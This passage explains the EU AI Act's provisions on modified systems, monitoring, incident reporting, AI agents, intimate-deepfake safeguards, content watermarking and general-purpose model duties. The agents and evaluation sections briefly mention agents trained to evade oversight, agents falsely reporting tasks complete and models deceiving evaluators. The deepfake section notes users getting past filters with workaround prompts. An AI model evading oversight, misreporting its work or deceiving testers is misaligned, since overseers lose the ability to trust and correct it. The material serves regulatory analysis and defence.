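Ferrario approaches these cases by asking when an artefact that changes remains the same artefact. On the philosophical theory he adapts, this depends on its function and on what counts as functioning properly, rather than on its parts. An AI system stays the same over time if its function, its requirements and the overall level to which it meets them stay the same. Ferrario argues that the Act already works in much this way, since the conformity assessment fixes the system's purpose and requirements, monitoring tracks its performance, and a substantial modification marks the start of a new system.

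Ferrario's main example is an imagined tool that sorts emergency patients in a hospital. When an outbreak hits older patients hardest, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's criteria, it is a different system unless the provider had planned the changes, because it now has to satisfy different requirements.

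To make such judgements easier, Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few bands, such as high, medium and low. The provider would consider reassessment when the system moved from one band to another, so small fluctuations would not trigger it. But a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. If retraining raised the ranking tool's recall from 80% to 84% but widened the career-break gap from 5 to 12 points, the combined score might not move. The Act's requirements apply separately, so a combined score could supplement limits on each measure but not replace them. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario has not tried it on a real system.

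Ferrario identifies a more practical gap, which is that the Act has no test for whether two products on sale at the same time are the same system. If a reseller offers the ranking tool under another name with a different interface, and the original turns out to discriminate, it is unclear whether that finding also applies to the reseller's version. Ferrario would treat the two as the same system if their purpose, requirements and current performance match. That works for deciding whether to reuse test evidence, but it is too strict for recalls. If both products contain the same faulty model, an authority should check both, even if their overall performance differs.

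### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

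The original company stops being the provider of that particular system. The hospital in Ferrario's example could become the provider of its own installation if its engineers' changes affected compliance. It would then need evidence for a model it did not build, although the original provider would have to supply documentation and technical access. Since both organisations altered the system, they would also need good version records to tell whose change caused a problem.

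An employer that retrains the ranking tool on its own hiring records runs the same risk. The vendor can reduce this risk by limiting customers to adjustments it has tested, such as cut-offs between Setting A and Setting B.

The Act is less clear about an employer that uses the unmodified recruitment tool to decide promotions. The rule on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and using the same software for another task may not count as modifying it. The employer would breach its duty to follow the instructions, but it might not become the provider. If it does not, nobody would have to produce evidence that the tool works for promotions.

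### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. The 2024 Act would have imposed a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the change is meant to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisations. If the template is published on the due date, recruitment vendors will have three months to use it before their duties begin.

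For the ranking tool, useful data would include complaints, recruiters' overrides, the share of scanned CVs and the results of random sampling of rejected files. Combining customers' data can reveal problems that no single employer could see. An employer that samples 100 rejected files expects about five qualified applicants and would learn little from finding seven. If 20 employers with similar applicants did the same, the vendor would expect about 105 in 2,000 files, and the total would rarely exceed 125 by chance. A total of 140, an average of seven per employer, would be a clear warning.

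Deployers must inform providers "where relevant", but Article 72 gives providers no explicit right to demand deployers' data. Providers should therefore include sampling and reporting terms in their contracts with deployers.

Articles 72 and 73 are outside the chapter that the legislators postponed, so it is unclear when they start to apply, as it is with the right to an explanation. Recruitment vendors can reasonably argue that they have nothing to report on before December 2027.

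### Reporting serious incidents

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. For a death, suspicion is enough. The final deadlines run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

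| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer. Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened, but providers that the AI Office supervises report to that office. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reporting only for breaches of fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties.

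The provider must investigate an incident without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. This need not delay a repair much, because the Act allows an incomplete first report. The provider can save a copy of the faulty version, notify the authorities and then fix the system.

Discrimination is harder to report on time than an injury. If monitoring shows that the career-break gap has grown from 5 to 15 points, the vendor knows there is a statistical difference, but not whether an employer has broken equality law. That depends on whether the employer can justify the difference, which a court may not decide for years. The "reasonable likelihood" test doesn't settle this, because it applies to the link between the system and the incident, not to whether an incident occurred. A cautious vendor would report anyway. It might have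 only two days to do so, because a discriminatory version in use across several countries could count as a widespread infringement.

### Old systems and safety updates

The exemption in Article 111 for systems already on the market lasts only until their design changes significantly. The recital on this exemption does not specify how much change ends it, and Cooley's advice that the design must remain "materially unchanged" is no more precise.

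Suppose a vendor releases the ranking tool in November 2027 with the original career-break flaw. Removing dates from the scoring would fix most of the problem, but an authority could well consider this a significant design change, and the vendor would have to meet all the high-risk requirements and complete a conformity assessment. If the vendor leaves the flaw alone, it has none of these duties and would not even have to monitor the tool or report incidents, because Article 111 exempts old systems from the whole Act except the bans.

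There are pressures in the other direction. Equality law still applies, so employers may refuse to keep buying a discriminatory tool. Small corrections and security patches are unlikely to count as significant changes. Vendors also often have to redesign software for commercial reasons, and a vendor may lose the exemption if its supplier withdraws the old language model, whatever the vendor does about safety.

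Even so, the rule probably discourages some safety updates, especially redesigns by small vendors that have no technical file. Nobody can measure the effect yet because the deadlines are still ahead. The Commission could issue guidance that a change made only to reduce risk is not significant, but this would be risky without a testing requirement, since a fix such as removing dates can have its own drawbacks. A final compliance date for all old systems, like the 2030 deadline for those that public authorities use, would remove the incentive to leave a flaw in place.

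### Agents

An AI agent plans a task, chooses tools such as email or a database, and carries out many steps with little human involvement. The Act does not mention agents as a category, so how it applies to them depends on their use. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, but one that uses the same technology to summarise meeting notes normally is not.

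An agent that can combine its tools in new ways is hard to keep to a fixed purpose. A recruitment agent with web access might start looking up applicants' social media accounts, although its provider assessed it only for comparing CVs with job descriptions. The provider of a general-purpose agent platform has a broader problem because it can't predict what customers will do. The paper advises such providers either to exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or to design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger.

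Foreseeing an agent's behaviour is harder still. The paper distinguishes three ways in which it can change:

- **Planned adaptation:** the agent chooses from a documented list of tools or uses information from the current session. This is not a substantial modification if the provider assessed it.
- **Learning after release:** the model's parameters change in use. This may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan and test for it.
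- **Emergent drift:** the agent finds new uses for its tools or accumulates memories that alter its behaviour. There may be no single update to assess.

The paper concludes that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market, because they cannot show that the agents still comply. This is a convincing reading of the requirements, but they do not yet apply. The exemption for old systems also depends on whether their design changes, not their behaviour. An agent released in November 2027 could therefore arguably stay exempt even if its behaviour drifted a long way, as long as nobody redesigned it.

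Human approval of every action quickly becomes impractical. If a recruitment agent takes five actions for each of 10,000 applicants, approving all 50,000 actions at ten seconds each takes a recruiter about 139 hours. Under the paper's interpretation, Article 14 requires prior approval only where the risk assessment shows it is needed, which will often be the case for irreversible actions such as sending emails or making payments. The paper suggests pausing only the steps that depend on the pending approval so the agent can continue with the rest.

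Instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent under control, since its training may have rewarded it for evading oversight. The paper also cites tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. It recommends that providers:

- list every external action, data flow, connected system and group of affected people
- issue credentials only for the action the agent is about to take, in addition to enforcing permissions outside the model
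- save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, so that engineers can replay its behaviour
- compare behaviour with the assessed version, and set thresholds that trigger a review

The saved versions are particularly useful because they let engineers distinguish a change in the agent from random variation. They do not determine how much drift is too much, and according to the paper, there are no mature methods for evaluating groups of agents. A recruitment vendor can avoid part of the problem by fixing the agent's list of tools, clearing its memory after each hiring round and requiring a recruiter to release rejection emails. These restrictions would make the agent less flexible, but the vendor would be much more likely to describe its behaviour accurately in the technical file.

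## Prohibited outputs and the marking of AI-generated content

Vendors of recruitment tools have until December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk requirements, but Articles 5 and 50 of the Act already bind them. Article 5 prohibits certain features and outputs, and Article 50 requires disclosure that an AI system or its output is artificial. Both articles apply whether or not a system is high-risk, and neither involves a conformity assessment.

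### Taking out emotion recognition

One of the eight original bans in Article 5 covers inferring emotions at work or in education, and vendors may have to remove a feature that does this from an otherwise legal product. The European Commission's guidelines on the original bans include practical examples but don't bind the courts.

Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool adds video interviews, with software that rates each applicant's enthusiasm from face and voice. The Act bans inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban most naturally covers hiring, since a recital cites the imbalance of power at work as a reason for it. An applicant's consent does not lift the ban.

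The vendor has to switch off the emotion model, remove its output from the scoring data and retrain any later model that learned from it. Hiding the enthusiasm score from recruiters would not be enough if it still fed into the ranking. The vendor can keep the video and score what applicants said. It is less clear whether the vendor can infer an applicant's mood from the wording of a transcript. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but the ban mentions only inferring emotions, so the vendor would be relying on the definition to narrow the ban.

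The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education protects a call centre's staff but not its customers, and both are on the same recording. Software that detects anger must therefore separate the speakers first and analyse only the customer. Emotion recognition remains legal elsewhere, although it will be classed as high-risk from December 2027. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the legislators for still allowing its use on migrants.

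### The ban on intimate deepfakes

In late December 2025 the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features, and large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls then appeared on the social network X (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Until then, EU law had dealt with such images through data protection, image rights and platform liability (Euronews, 2026). These rules mostly applied after somebody had made the picture, whereas the new ban applies to the tool used to make it.

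Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent and even if the material is wholly synthetic. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

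A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- **The system is meant for it.** Generating the material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudification" app that undresses people in uploaded photographs.
- **The system can do it and lacks protection.** The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

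The second situation also covers general image generators and chatbots, so companies must now find out whether these products can produce nudity, even if they have never considered it.

In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council exclude cartoonish or physically impossible bodies from the ban on intimate deepfakes, along with partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. Brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background doesn't count as manipulation, but making it more revealing does. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images of real people with their consent needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A box ticked by the person uploading the photograph would hardly qualify, because the person in the photograph may know nothing about it.

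The ban is narrower for deployers and depends on their purpose. A design agency that uses a poorly protected generator for furniture catalogues does not breach the ban, even if the generator once accidentally produces a nude. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes private use, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under criminal law, while the company that supplied the tool may have breached the AI Act.

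### Which safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could take:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design and output controls
- guardrails that check prompts while the system runs
- classifying and filtering content
- restrictions on use
- detecting abuse
- a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it

The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system will generate the material. The provider must account for known and foreseeable misuse, including ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. A filter that blocks the word "naked" but allows a request for a "transparent dress" would therefore be inadequate, because that workaround is obvious.

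The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital explaining it accepts a sufficient reduction. The recital's softer reading is the only workable one. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out that nobody can guarantee users will never get round a safeguard, and that people exchange new methods for doing so in online forums. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but that users can get past these blocks too.

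Suppose a provider's testers try 1,000 times to obtain a fake nude, using every trick they know, and fail every time. The provider can then be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 0.3% of the time. If users make 100,000 similar attempts a month, up to about 300 could still succeed. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether that is a sufficient reduction. Users will also find tricks that the testers missed, so the duty to correct misuse matters as much as testing before release.

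Testing whether a system will generate child abuse material itself carries a legal risk. The recitals treat red-teaming as legitimate where national law provides a "without right" defence, so a provider should check the law of the country where its testers work. Much of the testing can be done without producing images, because the team can check whether the system refuses a request before it generates anything.

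### A duty to achieve a result

The high-risk requirements largely let the provider decide how good the outcome must be, but for intimate deepfakes the legislators specified the outcome themselves. Excellent risk documentation is therefore no defence if a journalist can use an ordinary prompt to turn a stranger's photograph into a nude image in ten out of ten attempts.

This makes the ban much easier to check from outside. Anyone with an account can test a generator, whereas measuring the ranking tool's miss rate requires reliable labels for thousands of CVs. The ban also avoids most of the paperwork, because providers file nothing before release. But it is clear because nearly everyone agrees on what a fake nude is and that a generator should not make one without consent. People disagree about who is qualified for a job and how many errors are tolerable, so legislators could not simply rewrite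 Article 15 in the same way.

Even here, words such as "adequate" mean that a provider's process still matters to some extent. A provider accused of weak safeguards will need dated test results and a record of how quickly it fixed reported failures. The state of the art also improves, so protection that was adequate in December 2026 may not be adequate a year later.

### Openly released models

A company that runs its generator on its own servers can use every measure on the list. If it publishes the model for download, it can't rely on prompt guardrails, output filters or abuse detection, because these run on the user's computer, where the user can delete them. Data cleaning and refusal training shape the model itself, so their effects are harder to remove, though further training can undo them.

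Much therefore depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code that calls a filter surely doesn't, so a developer whose only safeguard is that line is exposed. Retraining the model on thousands of pornographic images probably does. The common case of an add-on that one person trains and thousands download falls between these. Training the add-on takes significant work but using it takes little, and the text doesn't settle whose effort counts.

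Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted whoever removes the safeguards to be liable, and feared that anything stricter would harm open development. Köver reports that the final rules take this approach and treat the modified model as a new system. The wording of Article 5 supports this only indirectly, through the exception for significant modifications. Under Recital 12, the release strategy, "such as open-source releases", affects which corrections are reasonable after misuse. A developer cannot recall a file that people have already copied, but it can publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one.

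One could also argue that the ban doesn't cover a model released without an interface, because Article 5 prohibits systems and a file of parameters alone may not be one. But the recital mentions open-source releases, which suggests that legislators expected the ban to cover at least some of them. Cleaning the training data is the best option for a developer that wants to comply on any reading, although a model trained without images of nude bodies will be worse at life drawing and medical illustration.

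### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep such apps from spreading. Starting with these platforms is sensible because an anonymous developer outside the EU can ignore a fine more easily than removal from an app store.

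National enforcement is uneven. Köver reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. But a Luxembourg official told Tech Policy Press that regulators there could not enforce the Act until parliament passed a national law. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Telling people that something is artificial

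Labels would do little for the victims of intimate deepfakes, who are harmed even if every viewer knows that the picture is fake. For other content, deception is a larger part of the harm, and Article 50 addresses it with five duties:

| Duty | Who must meet it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it | Provider | Standard editing help, or no substantial change to the input |
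| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | Lawful uses against crime |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter label for evidently artistic or satirical work |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

Under the Act, a deepfake is any image, audio or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake photograph of a flooded bridge therefore counts. The EU offers a set of icons for the visible labels.

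If the ranking tool includes a chatbot that asks applicants about their experience, the provider must design the chatbot to tell them that it is an AI. If the tool drafts rejection emails, the provider must mark the text as AI-generated. The employer doesn't have to label the emails, because they don't inform the public. The scores need no mark under Article 50, because a number in a ranking is not the kind of synthetic content the article covers.

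### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. When a generator creates a picture, it can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the picture's data. It then records in the metadata the hash, the time and the fact that an AI made the picture, and signs this record with a secret key. A browser or newsroom checks the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

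Metadata marking almost never mistakes a photograph taken by a person for a marked image, and it can record which tool made the image. But metadata is easy to lose. An article on Mondaq about the draft code of practice on marking explains that it can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload content. Taking a screenshot also removes it, even if nobody intends to.

### How a statistical watermark works

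A watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple scheme for text, before choosing each word, the generator uses a secret key and the previous word to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves. It then slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice, because several words would usually fit. A detector with the key divides the vocabulary in the same way and counts the green words to check whether there are more than chance would produce.

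About half the words in ordinary text are green, so a 200-word text has about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. Suppose the detector flags any text at least four standard deviations above that average, which means 129 or more green words. Only about one ordinary text in 40,000 would reach that by chance. If the generator picks green words 70% of the time, its texts average 140 green words and the detector catches most of them.

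Editing weakens the signal faster than one might expect. The division depends on the previous word, so replacing one word disturbs the count for that word and the next. If an editor replaces every fourth word, half the positions return to chance. The results under these assumptions are:

| Text | Average green words | Flag at | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words, unedited | 35 | 40 | 8% |
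| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 129 | 96% |
| 200 words, every fourth replaced | 120 | 129 | 10% |
| 1,000 words, every fourth replaced | 600 | 564 | 99% |

These figures are calculated for a simplified scheme, not measured on a product. They still show why a single detection rate means little unless it is reported with the text length, the amount of editing and the false alarm rate. A 50-word rejection email is too short to mark reliably in this way, and a full paraphrase by another language model would remove the signal even from a long text.

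Images offer more room for a mark because a generator can spread a faint pattern across millions of pixels, and a detector can still find it when some of them change. Designers aim for marks that survive compression, resizing and changes of format. Making marks that survive deliberate removal is much harder, because defences against a fixed list of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

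### The code of practice on marking

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". A voluntary code provides the details. Independent experts wrote it, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026 after two drafts, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code generally requires providers that sign it to combine several methods, because no single technique is enough. These providers will digitally sign the metadata and add an imperceptible watermark, and they may also keep fingerprints or logs of what they generate so that items can be looked up later. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says the C2PA standard is the only existing technology that meets the code's criteria for metadata. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European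 Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories also promise to make their marks non-removable "to the best of their abilities". Providers have limited ability to do this for watermarks in text.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. xAI, the developer of Grok, and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and some sell marking tools rather than generators, so the total is a poor guide to how much synthetic content is marked.

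A company that doesn't sign the code breaks no law, but it has to persuade each national authority that its own method works. Signatories can rely on the code's measures, and the European Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. Following the code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard, because a recital of the 2026 amendment states that the code creates no presumption of conformity.

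New AI generators have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026. Those already on the market had four more months, and Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this period ended on the day the ban on intimate deepfakes began. The deadline does not affect pictures people made earlier, which still circulate unmarked.

### What a mark can and cannot prevent

A mark on AI-generated content lets a platform label it automatically, helps a newsroom reject a fake quickly and can help an investigator identify the tool that made it. Marking works best when users have no reason to remove the mark, which is true of most people who use AI generators. A fraudster can strip the mark or use an open model that does not add one, and the Act does not require a private person who posts a deepfake to label it.

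A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose AI made 300 of 1,000 pictures, and 60% of those 300 still carry a detectable mark. A checker identifies 180 and finds no mark on the other 820, of which 120 are also AI-generated. The check lowers the probability that an unmarked picture is AI-generated from 30% to about 15%, so a reader who takes "no mark found" to mean "genuine" will still be wrong about 15% of the time.

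A mark also does not show that content is false, since an AI-generated diagram can be correct. Genuine content can mislead too, for example when a photograph has the wrong caption. If people learn to distrust everything marked, this gives others a reason to mark genuine content as AI-generated. Someone who copied a generator's watermark onto a real photograph of a crime could get the photograph dismissed as fake. Signed metadata from the camera would help the photographer prove that the photograph is real, provided the metadata had not been lost since it was taken.

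## Duties on providers of general-purpose models

Many chatbots and image generators that must mark their output run on large models from other companies. The Act also regulates the developers of those models, and their duties, in Articles 51 to 55, already apply. The company that supplies the ranking tool's language model therefore has to meet them now, while the tool's vendor is still preparing for December 2027.

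The Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission gave a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess does not count, however much computing power was used to train it.

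### What every provider must do

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and show it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
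4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties, and its documentation form covers much of the first two duties. Signatories commit to keeping the documentation up to date and passing the relevant parts to companies that build on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If such a company needs more information to comply with the Act, signatories have 14 days to supply it.

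Annex XII sets the minimum contents of this documentation, such as the model's intended tasks, input formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not mention error rates for particular groups of people, so the vendor of the ranking tool still has to run the career-break test itself.

EU copyright law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. The copyright policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these opt-outs. Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter promise that their web crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages of a website that crawlers should not visit. They also promise not to bypass paywalls and to take steps against output that infringes copyright.

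The Commission published a template for the public summary in July 2025. Providers use it to name the large public datasets they used, describe licensed and user data in general terms, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they scraped. Smaller companies can list fewer. A national newspaper could probably find itself on the list, but a photographer with a small website probably could not learn from even a complete summary whether her pictures are in the data. Outsiders also cannot check the list against the training data.

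Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and the model does not pose systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption does not cover models whose licence forbids commercial use. It partly makes sense, because anyone can examine an open model, but nobody can tell from the parameters which tests the developer ran or what it found. A recruitment vendor can therefore test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, but has no right under Article 53 to be told about failures the developer already knows of.

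### The compute threshold

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

A common estimate for the main training run of a language model is:

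**operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. For each training token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The same model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

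Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. A model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, fewer than the much smaller model above.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the total includes later training and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 4 × 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good answers, the total would reach 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

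A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering its benchmark results, its number of users and other criteria in Annex XIII. It can also change the threshold by delegated act as hardware and algorithms improve.

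Companies that modify somebody else's model can become model providers too. The July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to training on another 5 trillion tokens. A recruitment vendor that trains the model further on a billion tokens of CVs uses one 15,000th of the original compute, far below the threshold. If a company crosses it, its duties as a model provider cover only its own modification.

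The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork about models they barely changed. But it is a poor measure of risk, because a little further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

The same criticism applies to the main threshold, which is based on training compute. Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Models can also solve harder problems by using more compute after release, which the training total doesn't include. A large but badly trained model might exceed the threshold and still be useless to a criminal. A specialised biology model might be dangerous without being general-purpose.

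Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that it only determines who has to investigate. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but it can't know the model's abilities until it has tested them, and the law has to establish who must run thorough tests. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold mostly covers companies that can afford those tests. A provider can object if its model is wrongly included.

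The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold but less well for dangerous ones below it. The Commission can designate a smaller model only if it has reason to suspect it, and the model's provider has no duty to run the evaluations that would supply that reason. This problem grows with time. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. The threshold would still cover the most advanced new models, but it would miss smaller ones with abilities that had caused concern three years earlier.

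### From Article 55 to a working procedure

Article 55(1) requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure, but does not specify how. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies these four obligations as the chapter's main subject. Independent experts wrote the chapter, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the working-group chairs. Following it is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but does not bring the full presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

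Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The company first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept and who is responsible. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code and partly on California's law on frontier AI. METR (2025) released an earlier version into the public domain, so any company can adapt that version.

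When identifying risks, signatories must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks and write scenarios, such as one in which a criminal group with little expertise uses the model to break into hospital networks.

**Evaluations.** The tests have to bring out everything the model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the resources of the people who might misuse the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This can mean giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. Extra resources can greatly change the result. If the model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, an evaluator who tries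 once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators must also guard against a model that deceives them during the test.

**Deciding what is acceptable.** The company defines risk tiers before it knows the results, in measurable terms and mostly by what a model can do. For cyber offence, one tier might be the ability to break into a fully updated company network without human help. The company then compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or cancel it, and then assess the risk again. The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk.

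A provider might filter the training data, train the model to refuse to attack networks it has no permission to test, monitor how customers use it, or release it first to security researchers whose identity the provider has checked. These safeguards have to withstand people who try to get round them.

**Protecting the weights.** A model's weights are its learned parameters, and anyone who steals them can remove the model's refusals of harmful requests and run it without monitoring. Signatories must set a security goal of protecting the weights from at least non-state attackers and insiders. A model less capable than one already free to download is exempt, because a thief would gain little.

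Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip this step only if its model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise it must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

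The Code does not define "adequate" any further, so evaluators have to negotiate with the company they are evaluating. An evaluator who sees only the finished product may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that it does not display. How much damage a thief could do with the weights of the model in the example depends on which is true.

By the time it releases a model, the company gives the AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The report includes the results of internal and external tests. The office doesn't have to approve it before the company releases the model. Under the Code, the company has to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and models that are similarly safe to earlier ones are exempt. AI Frontiers describes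 publishing summaries as a requirement, without mentioning these limits.

**Incidents.** After release, the company has to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines run from the day it learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
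| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

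A company's refusal to sign one code is weak evidence of its attitude to the Act as a whole. Meta refused to sign one code but signed the code on marking AI-generated content.

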